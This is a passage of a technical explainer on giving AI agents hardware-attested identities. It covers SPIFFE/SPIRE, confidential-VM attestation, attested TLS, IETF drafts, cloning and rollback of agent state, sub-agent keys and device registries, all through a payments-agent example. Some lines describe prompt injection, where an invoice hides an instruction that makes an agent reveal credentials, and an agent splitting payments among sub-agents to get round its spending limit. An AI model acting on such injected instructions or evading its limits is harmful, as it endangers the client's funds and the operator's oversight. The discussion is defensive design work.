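|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | payments-agent | payments-agent | payments-agent |
| Image A, and a service account created for agent 17 | agent-17 | No match | agent-17 |
| Image A, and the helper in agent 17's VM | agent-17 | No match | No match if it runs in another VM |

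For the second row, the firm creates forty service accounts and writes forty entries. On a Linux machine without Kubernetes, forty user IDs would work the same way. This separates agents 17 and 18, but anyone who can start programs under agent 17's account can start another program that is identified as agent 17.

The third row relies on the SPIRE server giving every helper its own identity, which lets an entry restrict a name to one helper. If each confidential VM contains a helper, an entry can tie agent 17's name to one VM. A copy in a different VM gets no certificate until someone registers it. But the server must reliably tell the helpers apart, and evidence of image A alone wouldn't be enough.

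Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a demonstration that deploys one container image under several names, such as "summarizer-hr" and "summarizer-tech". A separate policy lists the departments whose documents each agent may open, and a new agent can't open anything until someone adds a rule for it. However, the certificates identify only the shared service through which the agents work, and the individual agent's name appears only in a token. A document store therefore relies on the token's issuer to identify the agent making a request. Red Hat's design can also give each agent its own SPIFFE name where the deployment allows it.

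### Why a hardware-attested host isn't enough

Suppose the firm's server passes node attestation with its physical TPM, and agent 17 then gets a certificate from SPIRE. The TPM attests only to the software that the host loaded, not to agent 17's name. The host helper then identifies the calling process from information supplied by the host's kernel, which it accepts without further checks. An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw, or an operator who controls the kernel, can therefore make another process look like agent 17.

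Vega's threat analysis includes such kernel attacks. It also warns that, in the Kubernetes setup it describes, the helper doesn't verify the identity of the component it queries for container information unless the operator turns that check on. The document dates from 2020, so that setting may have changed, but the reliance on the kernel is part of the design.

The same concern came up in July 2026 at a meeting of WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), an IETF working group on credentials for running software. According to the minutes, a participant asked the group to add remote attestation to its architecture document because some workloads don't trust the local helper.

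For agent 17's certificate to depend on hardware evidence, the firm has to treat the agent's VM as the host:

1. Run the helper inside agent 17's confidential VM. The kernel that the helper asks is then one that the vTPM has measured and that the server's operator can't alter.
2. Run no other agent in that VM. If the kernel names the wrong process, the certificate at least stays with agent 17's own software.
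3. Let the vTPM create the private key, and send only the public key to the issuer. This means changing the normal procedure, in which the helper creates the key.
4. Have the issuer check the whole chain from AMD's root key to agent 17's signing key before it signs anything. SPIRE accepts plug-ins for new kinds of attestation, but Vega advises caution with plug-ins from third parties.
5. Have the issuer record agent 17's endorsement key and refuse the name to a VM with a different one until someone approves the change.
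6. Require new evidence for every renewal.

The last step matters because a new certificate can depend on old evidence. Some node attestation methods are safe to use only once, so SPIRE lets helpers renew their own certificates without repeating the attestation. An agent's certificate could be ten minutes old while the hardware evidence behind it is three weeks old. Repeating the attestation every hour adds little overhead. Even at the 8.3 s that Omega needed to attest its platform, agent 17 would spend about 200 s a day on it (24 × 8.3 s).

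Whoever runs the issuer can defeat all six steps. The SPIRE server holds the signing keys, so its operator can issue a certificate in agent 17's name for any key. An attacker who gets into the server's database can register their own programs, as Vega warns. If the firm runs the server, the payment service receives a valid certificate but must rely on the firm's claim that someone checked the hardware.

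The payment service could avoid this by running the issuer itself or choosing an independent one. It could also ask for the verifier's signed result along with the certificate and check that both contain the same public key. Several proposals would put the evidence into the credential. One is a draft on carrying attestation evidence in identity tokens. IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments*, a mid-2026 list of the WIMSE group's documents, lists it as an individual's proposal that the group hadn't adopted.

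### Tying the evidence to the connection

Most secure connections on the internet use TLS (Transport Layer Security). A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys and at least one presents a certificate. In mutual TLS both sides present one, so the handshake shows that the caller can use the private key for its certificate. But it doesn't stop a dishonest program from relaying agent 18's report as its own.

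Attested TLS prevents this by making the report depend on the connection. The two ends of a TLS connection can use their shared secrets to calculate a number that differs for every connection. Suppose the dishonest program's connection to the payment service has the number 310, and its connection to agent 18 has the number 455. Agent 18 includes 455 in the hash it puts in report data. The payment service checks for a hash made with 310, so it rejects the report. This works only if image A takes the number from its own connection and never accepts one from the caller, so the verifier also has to know that the measured code does this.

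IETF's *Pre-, Intra- and Post-handshake Attestation* (2026) classifies designs by when attestation happens. Before the handshake, agent 17 can prepare a report and reuse it, which is fast, but the report can't contain anything from the new connection. Attestation during the handshake can include a fresh nonce, but the connection can't open until the hardware responds. Attestation after the handshake can be repeated whenever the payment service needs new evidence, but the application might start sending data before the check has finished. According to the minutes of a November 2025 meeting, IETF's *SEAT*, a participant named Wouters doubted that formal analysis could settle how to prevent this.

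The IETF's SEAT working group (*Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport*) is developing attested TLS. Its charter allows new TLS extensions but rules out changes to existing messages or to the way TLS derives its keys. The attestation evidence must be fresh for each connection and tied to it. Sheffer and co-authors (2026) have proposed extensions that work with any attestation technology and let both sides attest. In July 2026 the group adopted the use cases that Mihalcea edits as an official draft, but the protocol is unfinished.

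In one of those use cases, which closely matches agent 17's situation, an AI agent has kept a connection open for a long time and is about to do something with serious consequences, such as start a payment. The draft calls for new evidence at that moment, over the same connection, covering the agent's current permissions, policy settings and enabled capabilities. The payment service could require this for a €40,000 invoice but not for a €40 one.

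Attested TLS has a practical limitation when a service puts a proxy in front of its servers, as large services often do. The agent's TLS connection ends at the proxy, so the payment software behind it can't check the connection's number itself. At the July WIMSE meeting, Reddy and Ritz proposed sending the evidence in two new HTTP headers, which the proxy can forward. A participant objected that the evidence must be tied to the session and pointed to a known vulnerability. Reddy replied that each request contains a unique nonce. The nonce doesn't seem sufficient on its own, because a dishonest program can pass it on to agent 18.

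Signing the request is a better answer. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes two WIMSE methods for this. In one, the agent signs a short-lived token that identifies the intended recipient and includes a unique number. In the other, it signs parts of the HTTP request, including a hash of the contents. Suppose agent 17 signs the payee, the amount and a unique number with the key that the hardware evidence covers. A dishonest program can then forward the request, but it can't change the payment or have it carried out twice.

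### Separating the agent from the person it works for

Agent 17 pays invoices for a client, so the payment service needs to identify both the agent that sent the request and the person who authorised it. If the agent logs in as the client's finance manager, the payment log will show payments by the finance manager. NIST's *Back to the Future* describes users sharing their credentials with agents as a common habit that leaves nobody clearly accountable. It recommends that agents have their own identifiers and permissions, linked to the user or system that operates them.

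OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing the password. The finance manager logs in to an authorization server and approves the access that agent 17 requested. Agent 17 proves its own identity to the server and receives an access token. According to Kasselman and colleagues, the token contains the agent's name in a field called client_id and the user's name in one called sub.

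Red Hat's demonstration instead puts the agent in sub and the user in a field called act. RFC 8693, the token-exchange standard the demonstration builds on, uses act for the party doing the acting, so a service that followed the standard would treat the user as working for the agent. If the payment service misread the fields this way, it might block the finance manager instead of agent 17. The service's operator has to agree on the meaning of each field with everyone who issues tokens to its callers.

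Having both names also lets a system apply both the user's limits and the agent's. In Red Hat's design, an agent may do only what its user's permissions and its own policy both allow. If the finance manager can approve payments up to €50,000 and agent 17's limit is €5,000, agent 17 can pay up to €5,000.

Rampalli told the July WIMSE meeting that sub-agents, which are agents started by other agents, often use their parent's credentials, so every request appears to come from the parent. Keeping agent 17's key in a vTPM doesn't solve this, because agent 17 can still sign requests that a sub-agent wrote. The payment service can tell the two apart only if the sub-agent has its own name and key.

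Kasselman and colleagues also forbid giving the language model access to any credentials. Otherwise, somebody could hide an instruction in an invoice that makes the model reveal them. The program around the model should hold the token and use the key.

### What the standards require in late 2026

The draft by Kasselman and colleagues is the IETF's most direct work on agent identity. Its authors come from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies. It treats agents as ordinary running software and requires each one to have exactly one identifier, which can be a SPIFFE name. But this requirement doesn't settle whether two running copies of the same software count as one agent or two.

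The draft says that storing keys in a TPM or secure enclave lowers the risk of theft but isn't "required for interoperability". Before granting a credential, an issuer may consider TEE evidence, software measurements or even an operator's assurance, but the draft doesn't prescribe any of these. At the July meeting several participants supported the draft, while one objected that it confused definitions. By September the WIMSE group had adopted it and replaced it with the group's own version, which is official work of the group but not a finished standard. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, Huawei, 2026) had separately proposed giving agents independent identities, and that proposal had an expiry date of 1 September.

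The US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of the standards agency NIST, is considering a project on agent identity. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe the project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and ask the public whether agent identities should be tied to particular hardware, and how to enforce that. They list SPIFFE and SPIRE among the standards under consideration. The first phase would cover only agents inside an organisation. It would leave out external agents from untrusted sources, and the payment service has to treat agent 17 as one of these.

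The paper drew over 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo's (2026) announcement of a talk planned for November. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the NCCoE project's web page, still invites comments and leaves open whether there will be a demonstration.

| Work | Stage | Hardware evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | In wide use | Optional; depends on the kind of node attestation |
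| WIMSE draft on agents | Adopted by the group, unfinished | Optional |
| Drafts that put evidence in WIMSE credentials | Individual proposals in mid-2026 | Central to the proposals |
| SEAT's attested TLS | Drafts | Attestation is the purpose; the technology is left open |
| NCCoE project | Collecting comments | An open question |

Large cloud providers also sell identities for individual agents, including Microsoft (Entra Agent ID), Amazon (AgentCore Identity) and Google. A separate name for each agent doesn't by itself show that hardware protects the agent's key, since a provider can create names in its account system without any attestation. A buyer should ask whether the issuer requires a signed hardware report before it grants an identity, where the private key is generated, and whether an outside service can see the evidence. If it can't, the service has to trust the provider, as it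 does with a vTPM that the provider runs.

None of these efforts requires a firm to give agent 17 a hardware-backed identity, so the payment service has to make that a condition of doing business.

### What the payment service checks

Before the first payment, the payment service decides which issuers and verifiers it trusts and stores their public keys safely, because anyone who can replace those keys can invent agents that it will accept. It also decides what to do when a caller offers no hardware evidence. Mihalcea wants connections to continue without attestation if one side doesn't support it. That is sensible for general use, but a dishonest caller could claim not to support attestation, so the payment service should refuse callers that offer no evidence.

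When agent 17 sends a request, the service runs these checks in order and stops at the first failure:

1. Does the certificate lead to an issuer that the service trusts for this firm's agents, and is it still valid?
2. Did the caller prove in the handshake that it can use the matching private key?
3. Does a recent result from a trusted verifier show genuine hardware, image A, acceptable firmware and no debugging? Does the result contain the same public key as the certificate?
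4. Is the evidence tied to this connection or, behind a proxy, did the attested key sign this exact request?
5. Is the name in the certificate agent 17's, and is the key the one on record for agent 17? A different key may belong to a second copy.
6. Did a trusted authorization server issue the user's token for use at this service, and is the token still valid? Does it name the same agent as the certificate?
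7. May both the client's finance manager and agent 17 make this payment, to this payee and for this amount?
8. If the amount is large, does new evidence over the same connection show that agent 17's settings and permissions are still acceptable?

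## Keeping keys through restarts without letting an agent be copied

Agent 17's VM will eventually stop, whether for a server update or because a program crashes. An ephemeral vTPM then loses its keys, and somebody has to approve new ones. Saving the keys would let agent 17 resume quickly, but the host's operator could copy the saved file or restore an older version.

Murik (2022) raised this problem with other Linux developers in *Secure vTPMs for confidential VMs*, using disk encryption as an example. Computers often use TPMs to unlock encrypted disks, and a new vTPM can't do that unless somebody re-encrypts the disk key for it.

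Even an ordinary reboot raises the problem. According to slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source conference, the hardware locks a confidential VM's processor state at launch, so a reset requires a new VM with a new encryption key. Red Hat says it is still looking for ways to keep state confidential between reboots.

### Sealing

Sealing means encrypting data so that only a particular environment can decrypt it. A TPM can seal a disk key to chosen PCR values and release it only while the registers hold those values. On Intel's SGX, the processor derives the sealing key from its own secret and the identity of either the program or its developer (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026, *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*). *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) describes a storage system for confidential VMs that seals data to a key pair generated at boot, whose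 public key is in the hardware report.

| Data sealed to | Can agent 17 decrypt it after a restart? | Can agent 18 decrypt it? |
|---|---|---|
| PCR values in agent 17's vTPM | Only if the vTPM's own keys survive | No |
| A key derived from the processor and the program | Yes, on the same processor | Yes on SGX; on AMD, if the derivation inputs match |
| A key pair generated at boot | No, somebody has to send the data again | No |

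Sealing keeps the data secret and reveals tampering, but it doesn't show whether the data is the latest version or how many VMs have loaded it.

### Unlocking a vTPM's stored state at boot

A vTPM can keep its identity if something decrypts its stored state before the operating system starts. Steffen and Garzarella (2024), in *COCONUT SVSM*, call their method early attestation:

1. The SVSM, the small module that contains the vTPM, starts first. It has no network software, so a proxy program on the host carries its messages to an attestation server.
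2. The server acts as a key broker, as the project's documentation, COCONUT-SVSM's *Attestation*, describes. Once the SVSM passes attestation, the server sends it the key for the stored state, encrypted so that the proxy can't read it.
3. The SVSM decrypts the state and starts the vTPM with its old endorsement key, counters and storage.
4. The VM's firmware and Linux start and extend the PCRs. If the values are right, the vTPM releases the disk key.

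Linux doesn't have to take part in the attestation, so existing versions need few changes. For the first boot, *SVSM vTPM* (Carvalho, Garzarella and Fanelli, 2024) suggests that the VM's owner create the encrypted state file. The launch digest doesn't cover this file, so the digest is the same whichever version of the file the host supplies.

In *SVSM initiated early attestation / guest secrets injection*, Berrangé (2023) listed the order of work: a vTPM without stored state, then attestation by the SVSM, then saved state. The abstract of the talk *COCONUT SVSM* (KVM Forum, September 2025) mentions progress on saved state, but the documentation still describes the attestation services as "experimental at present".

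### One snapshot, two agents

In a rollback, the host gives a VM an old version of its saved state. In cloning, the host starts several VMs from the same saved state. The host can't copy a running confidential VM's encrypted memory into another VM, but it can copy whatever the VM saves to disk.

Suppose agent 17 saves its vTPM state and working files at noon, when invoice 88, for €4,000, is unpaid. The attestation server releases the state key to any VM with the right launch digest. The operator starts two VMs, 17a and 17b, from the noon snapshot. Both have the same signing key, with public key hash 381, and both pay invoice 88.

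| What the payment service can check | 17a | 17b |
|---|---|---|
| Valid certificate from a trusted issuer | Yes | Yes |
| Caller can use the matching private key | Yes | Yes |
| Genuine hardware running image A | Yes | Yes |
| Key on record for agent 17 | 381 | 381 |
| Request's unique number not used before | Yes | Yes |
| Report ID | 4471 | 9026 |

Each copy picks its own unique number, so the payment service treats the requests as two separate payments. Only the report IDs differ, and a new report ID doesn't prove cloning because a legitimate restart also produces one. Two report IDs in use at the same time would be a warning sign, but someone has to record the IDs and demand new evidence from both copies.

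Rollback can do damage even when only one copy of an agent is running. If agent 17 keeps its own tally of a €20,000 daily limit, restoring the noon snapshot at five o'clock erases the afternoon's spending from the tally. The payment service should therefore enforce such limits itself. Carvalho and colleagues warn that a rollback can also undo updates to Secure Boot, the firmware's check on which boot software may run. An old kernel with a known flaw might then be able to boot again.

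### What research on cloned enclaves found

Briongos and colleagues examined 72 SGX applications and found that cloning could harm 14 of them. Three of the 14 already used monotonic counters, which can go up but never down, to prevent rollback. **A counter can show that saved state is the latest version, but not that only one copy is running from it.**

Databases did worst, with 64% vulnerable to cloning. If the host connects two users to different copies, each gets answers from a properly attested database but doesn't see the other's updates. Cloning also weakened services that mix many people's requests to hide who sent which. If the host gives each user a separate copy, their requests are no longer mixed with anyone else's.

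The 20% figure is rough because the researchers took the applications from two public lists and worked mainly from published designs. More than half of the applications had no complete public code. SGX also cannot distinguish two copies of a program on the same machine, whereas AMD's hardware can, using its report ID. But the payment service identifies agent 17 by its key, so a copied key causes the same problem on AMD's hardware.

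An earlier paper from the same team, *No Forking Way* (2023), presented CloneBuster, which lets an enclave look for traces of its own copies in the processor's cache. In tests, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed copies and false alarms, reached 0.99 out of 1. CloneBuster needs no outside party, but it can't find a copy on another machine. The paper also warns that counter services made up of several enclaves are themselves vulnerable to cloning during setup.

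### Counters on a remote server

Early SGX hardware had trusted counters, but Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV don't (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025, *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*), so something outside the VM has to keep the count. Whenever the program saves its state, it increases the counter and signs a hash of the state together with the new value. When it loads the state again, it rejects any version whose number doesn't match the counter.

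Steffen and Garzarella propose a boot counter. The attestation server issues a number at each boot, and the SVSM saves it in the encrypted state. If agent 17 boots with number 8 and runs for three weeks, the server can detect state restored from the previous boot, because it contains 7. But every version saved during those three weeks contains 8, so the operator could apparently restore any of them unnoticed.

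CVM-Store updates its counter much more often. It groups writes into batches called epochs and sends one number per epoch to a remote service. A crash loses at most one epoch if the system waits for the service to confirm each number, and up to two if it doesn't. In the tests, updates were between 1 and 281 ms apart.

Agent 17 could record each payment as its own epoch and wait for confirmation before sending the request. Sommer and colleagues report that existing counter services take 1 to 76 ms per update. Even at 76 ms, 200 payments a day would add about 15 s of waiting in total.

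Some restores are legitimate. If agent 17 reads a poisoned invoice at two o'clock, the firm may want to return it to its noon state, but a strict counter would block this. Burke and colleagues built REBOUND, which allows a restore if a policy authorises it and records the restore and the reason for it in a log that reveals tampering. In tests on software releases, it added less than a second to simple builds and under 5% to complex ones.

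Restoring agent 17 also erases its record of invoices paid since noon. The firm has to reload that record from the payment service's log before the agent resumes, or the agent may pay those invoices again.

### Making sure that only one copy can act

Steffen and Garzarella propose to prevent cloning by having the user announce each boot to the attestation server. The server would release the state key once, then refuse to release it again until the next announcement. This was still a plan in 2024.

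The operator couldn't start both 17a and 17b from one announcement, but could falsely report that 17a had crashed. The firm would then announce another boot, and 17b would get the state key while 17a was still running. A dishonest firm could announce two boots, so the payment service needs someone independent to control the announcements.

A lease prevents a false crash report from letting two copies use agent 17's name at once. The issuer gives one VM the right to use the name for, say, ten minutes, and the VM must keep renewing the lease to retain that right. If 17a stops renewing, the issuer waits for the lease to expire before giving the name to 17b. After a real crash, agent 17 is offline for up to ten minutes. A shorter lease would reduce the wait but require more renewals than the 144 a day that ten-minute leases need.

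The payment service must check the lease against its own clock on every request, including requests over a connection that is already open. It can't leave this check to agent 17, because the operator can pause the VM for an hour and then resume it. The lease also has to name a key that exists in only one VM. If it named the saved key, 17a and 17b could both use the lease.

**The safest arrangement is to save agent 17's data but never its signing key.** CVM-Store works similarly, with each VM generating a new key pair at boot. A trusted party sends the VM its storage key and counter settings only after a new attestation, which took about 188 ms in tests. If the host attaches an old disk image, the counter value in it doesn't match the counter service. A VM that the trusted party hasn't approved never receives the storage key.

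For agent 17, the issuer would record a new signing key at each start and stop accepting the previous one. The agent would keep its name, invoices and conversation history. As with key release, the agent couldn't restart while the issuer is down, and the payment service would have to trust the issuer not to approve two VMs at once.

### The generation ID, and why fresh keys may not be fresh

Ordinary VMs often restart from snapshots that include memory. If 17a and 17b both restart with the same random-number state, they may generate the same new key. Repeated random numbers can be even worse with ECDSA, a common signature scheme. If both copies sign different messages with the same key and the same random number, anyone who has the two signatures can calculate the private key.

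UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a warning signal for this situation. The hypervisor gives the VM a random 128-bit generation ID and changes it whenever it clones the VM or restores it from a snapshot or backup. The ID stays the same through a pause, reboot or live migration (moving a VM to another host while it runs). When the ID changes, software in the VM should reseed its random-number generators and replace anything that has to be unique.

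Programs don't always do this. Chalios (2022) pointed out that Linux had begun to reseed the kernel's random number generator, while other generators and identifiers stayed identical after a clone. Itazuri (2026), in *ptp*, describes a Linux change that adds a second counter for snapshot restores and a way to notify ordinary programs so they can react too.

The generation ID helps against accidents but not against a dishonest operator. QEMU's *Virtual Machine Generation ID Device* describes it as a way for the host's management software to notify the VM, so an operator who wants undetected copies can leave the ID unchanged.

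### Forked agents and sub-agents

Cloud platforms also clone programs on purpose. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) discusses services such as AWS Lambda, which run short programs on demand. Starting from scratch is slow, so a platform can prepare a program once, save its memory, and start every new copy from that snapshot.

The same method would suit agents. If agent 17 has spent twenty minutes reading a client's supplier contracts, a platform could fork it into eight copies that each handle one invoice, without any of them rereading the contracts. But all eight would also have agent 17's key.

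The 2021 paper proposes a setting that makes the system wipe marked memory when it suspends a VM, which would keep the key out of the snapshot. The host can't take a usable snapshot of a confidential VM's memory from outside, so Agent 17's software would have to send the conversation history to eight new VMs over encrypted connections, and it could leave the key out.

Unlike a fork, a sub-agent starts with its own instructions and doesn't have the parent's full memory. In both cases, somebody has to decide what key the child gets.

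| Choice | How the child gets its key | What the log shows | If the child misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherit | It uses agent 17's key | Agent 17 | The payment service has to block agent 17 and every child |
| Derive | Agent 17 calculates it from its own secret and a label, such as "agent-17/3" | The child's label | The service can block the child's key, but agent 17 could have signed with it too |
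| Enrol anew | The child generates it in its own VM, and the issuer checks the evidence | The child's own name, linked to agent 17 | The service can block the child alone |

Deriving the children's keys is quick because it doesn't involve the issuer. But 17a and 17b would derive the same keys, so a clone of the parent could also impersonate its children. Alternatively, each child could generate its own key and agent 17 could sign a certificate for it. Agent 17 then can't sign as the child, but it can still certify children that don't exist, and its certificate doesn't show where the child's key is.

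A child that only returns results to agent 17 doesn't need a key for outside services, because agent 17 signs the request and is accountable for it. A child that makes payments itself should enrol as a new agent, even if its VM takes 18 s to start, as in Omega's tests. The issuer should give it no more authority than agent 17 has and limit the number of children. Otherwise, agent 17 could get around its own spending limit by splitting payments among them.

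A fork inherits its parent's memory even if it gets a new key. If agent 17 read a malicious instruction at two o'clock, every fork made from it after that has the instruction in its memory too. The issuer should record each fork's parent and when the fork was made, so that an investigator can find the affected copies and the payment service can cut them all off if necessary.

### Moving agent 17 to another server

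If the firm shuts agent 17 down and restarts it on another server, its name and program stay the same, but much of the hardware evidence changes.

| Item | After the move |
|---|---|
| Name | Same |
| Launch digest | Same, if the VM has the same software and configuration |
| Chip ID, and the chip's signing key | Different |
| Firmware versions | Possibly different, and perhaps too old for the verifier |
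| Report ID | Different |
| Keys derived from the chip's secret | Different, so files sealed with them are unreadable |
| vTPM endorsement key | Different, unless the stored vTPM state moves too |

A legitimate move and a clone on a second server look the same to the payment service, because in both cases an unfamiliar processor attests to agent 17's identity. But after a legitimate move, the old copy can no longer act.

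In Sommer and colleagues' design, the trusted party coordinates the move. The old VM saves its last epoch and shuts down. The trusted party removes it from the counter service and registers a new instance with the same expected state. It then starts and attests the new VM, sends it the storage key and connects the disk. The new VM resumes only if the epoch on the disk matches the one in the counter service. The trusted party could also wait for agent 17's old lease to expire before registering a new signing key, so that a VM the operator only pretended to shut down could no longer make payments.

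CVM-Store doesn't support live migration, and Coconut-SVSM's developers were still considering support for it in September 2025. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes TALOS, a system that moves running enclaves together with their counter values. If the destination doesn't load the values correctly, the process terminates. Without correctly loaded counter values, an enclave could arrive with its data intact but no way to check whether the data was out of date.

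## Proving or hiding that agents share a machine

The chip ID in a hardware report can reveal that agent 17 has moved to another server, or that it shares a processor with agent 18. Some services want this information, but some firms and their clients would rather keep it private.

An online marketplace that gives every new agent a free trial may want to count machines, because forty agents on one server may belong to a single customer who wants forty trials. A bank sending confidential files to an agent may care more about where the machine is, because someone who keeps the server at home can attack the hardware undisturbed. But when two agents on the same server work for different clients, each client may want to keep its suppliers from finding out that it uses the same firm as a competitor.

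### A registry that allows one identity per device

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many by creating many identities. Software keys cost nothing to create, so one defence is to tie each identity to a piece of hardware that somebody has to buy. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an individual submission to the IETF, proposes a worldwide registry for AI agents and robots that works this way. Drake is affiliated with 1id.com, which enrols agents under the scheme and so has an interest in its success. The company had enrolled a little over twenty test identities by May 2026.

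An agent applies to a company called a registrar, which checks the agent's hardware evidence and sends a hash identifying the device to a central registry. If the device already backs another identity, the registry refuses. Otherwise the agent gets a permanent identifier. The tokens it later presents to services name one of five trust tiers:

| Tier | Evidence | What the firm needs for forty identities |
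|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A physical TPM with its manufacturer's certificate | Forty TPMs, so normally forty machines |
| Portable | A smart card or USB security token with its manufacturer's attestation | Forty cards or tokens |
| Enclave | A key in a secure enclave | Forty keys |
| Virtual | A vTPM, or a key that a cloud operator protects | Forty keys |
| Declared | An ordinary software key | Forty keys |

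At the sovereign and portable tiers, a device can back only one identity, even after the agent retires. The other tiers have no such limit. In version 03 of the draft, from May 2026, Drake conceded that the virtual tier is "not Sybil-resistant against hypervisor operator", because the operator controls vTPM creation. Version 05, from October, doesn't claim physical scarcity for enclaves either.

Version 05 also closes two loopholes that let one device back several identities. Under version 03, a device could back one identity per namespace (a separate section of the registry), and any organisation with an internet domain could open a namespace. Version 05 has a single namespace for real use. The second loophole arose because a TPM often has several certified endorsement keys, for different signature schemes, so a registrar that accepted any of them could give one chip several identities.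 Registrars must now use one particular key, which the TPM re-creates during enrolment.

### What the rule does to the forty agents

The server has one TPM, so it gets one sovereign identity. If all forty agents used that identity, the payment service would again have only a certificate for the whole machine. Drake intends an identity for each independently accountable actor, not for each running copy. The firm could therefore register the server as one actor and distinguish the agents by SPIFFE names. That would suit the marketplace, but the payment service would still need separate keys for the agents.

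The agents could instead register separate identities at the virtual tier with their own vTPMs, but the firm could then get a forty-first identity by starting another VM. An ephemeral vTPM also loses its key in a crash, and an agent can add a new key only if a key already on its record signs the change. After a crash, agent 17 would lose control of its identifier for good unless it had registered a backup key stored elsewhere. Whoever held the backup key could act as agent 17.

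The firm could also plug forty USB tokens into the server. If each token costs €50, the total would be €2,000, which the firm could probably afford. But the keys would then be outside the confidential VMs, and the host would carry every command between a VM and its token, so the operator could have agent 17's token sign a request from agent 18. The tokens would limit the number of identities but would not tie each key to its VM.

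The rule is most useful against mass abuse because, at €50 a token, 10,000 false identities would cost €500,000 instead of almost nothing. It is less useful against an attacker who is wealthy or who can use the TPMs in thousands of hacked PCs.

The rule also excludes some honest users. A small developer who rents cloud VMs usually gets only vTPMs. Somebody who buys a used server can't register its TPM if the previous owner already registered it, because the registry never releases a device. Services can accept the lower tiers, but Drake gives the example of a high-security financial service that accepts only sovereign and portable identities. Such a service would reject agent 17, even though the agent's key is in a well-protected VM.

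Services also have to trust the registrars. A dishonest registrar can register devices that don't exist, and as Drake acknowledges, the central registry can detect only duplicates.

Even forty sovereign identities wouldn't prove that forty agents run on forty machines. The firm could buy forty old laptops and have each one sign for an agent on the server. The registry limits how many identities a TPM can back, but it doesn't show where each agent runs.

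### Linking the VM to a machine in a data centre

A confidential VM's report shows what software started and that the processor is genuine, but not where the processor is. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for proving the processor's location, called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). DCEA combines the VM's hardware report with a TPM quote. The processor's manufacturer vouches for the report, and the cloud provider vouches for the TPM by certifying its endorsement key.

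The two pieces of evidence must come from the same machine. Suppose the firm runs agent 17 in its own basement and also rents a server from a cloud provider. Agent 17's VM produces a genuine report in the basement. The firm forwards the verifier's TPM request to the rented server, which returns a genuine quote with the right nonce. Both pieces pass their own checks, but together they falsely indicate that agent 17 runs in the cloud provider's building. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match proxy attack.

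Their stronger design is for a bare-metal server, a whole physical machine on which the customer installs the hypervisor. On Intel hardware it works like this:

1. As the server starts, a processor feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and the vTPM program into PCRs 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The vTPM creates an attestation key that works only while those registers hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public key.
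3. Software inside the confidential VM puts the hash of that key in its own hardware report.
4. The verifier checks the nonces, the hash and the certificates from Intel and the cloud provider. It also compares the vTPM's PCRs with the runtime registers in the hardware report, because both should record the same start-up.

The provider's certificate for the physical TPM identifies the machine. The comparison in step 4 can't do this, because two servers with identical software produce identical values.

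With an ordinary rented confidential VM, the verifier can still compare the two sets of measurements, but it has to trust the provider to run the vTPM honestly.

### What the proof covers and what the method costs

Rezabek and colleagues prove their result by comparing DCEA with an imaginary processor that can always prove its location truthfully. They argue that no outside observer could distinguish the two, even when other protocols run at the same time. If R is the VM's report and Q is the TPM quote, the result is roughly:

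Accept(R, Q) ⟹ machine(R) = machine(Q)

The proof shows that if the verifier accepts the two together, both came from the same machine. This holds even if an attacker controls all the host's software and can change, delay or replay messages. The proof assumes that the processor and TPM are genuine and have no unknown hardware flaws, and that the provider certifies only TPMs in its own data centres and doesn't tamper with the machines.

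The protection also seems to require that the approved software refuse requests relayed from other machines, and whoever approves the software should check that it does. Step 2 stops a server with altered software from using the key, but in the basement example the rented server can run the approved software. If that software accepted relayed requests, the VM in the basement could put the rented server's key hash in its own report.

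A provider could allow a more direct check by publishing a list of the identifiers of all its processors. Intel's report contains an identifier unique to the processor, so a verifier could check whether agent 17's processor is on the list. Unlike DCEA, the list wouldn't show which hypervisor runs on the machine.

Rezabek and colleagues ran each operation 500 times. A vTPM quote took about 0.3 s, a hardware report on Google's cloud 0.05 s and the comparison of measurements 0.2 s. They put the total at roughly 0.6 s. But on a local bare-metal server, the hardware report alone took about 1.1 s, which would raise the total to 1.6 s, so the 0.6 s total looks too low for the stronger design.

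Agents that start together also have to queue for the physical TPM in step 2. At about 0.4 s per signature, the last of forty agents would wait about 16 s.

The firm in the example can't currently use DCEA. Its server has AMD processors, which lack the runtime registers the method requires, and no cloud provider vouches for its TPM. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could certify privately owned servers in tamper-evident cases. Of the five cloud providers they compared, only Google offered everything required for the bare-metal design.

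On suitable hardware, the method could also show that agents share a machine, because their evidence would trace back to the same physical TPM. The researchers propose a public register of vTPM attestation keys to detect cloned keys. If each entry also identified the key's machine, anyone could count the registered keys on each machine. The marketplace would find that useful, but the firm's clients might object.

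### How shared hardware links agents

Even without a public register, services can compare the evidence they receive.

| What a service sees | What it can link |
|---|---|
| AMD's chip ID, or the chip's own signing key | All confidential VMs on that processor |
| Intel's processor identifier | All confidential VMs on that processor |
| The physical TPM's endorsement key | Everything that relies on that TPM |
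| A cloud provider's vTPM certificate | Often the region and data-centre zone |

A host can blank the chip ID in AMD's attestation reports, but the reports of agents 17 and 18 can still be traced to the same chip if it signs both with its own key.

The payment service and the document store could combine their records to work out which clients use the firm. An attacker who rents VMs from a cloud provider could use the same identifiers to check whether one of those VMs shares a processor with a victim, and could then try to spy on the victim from that VM.

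### Ways to hide the machine

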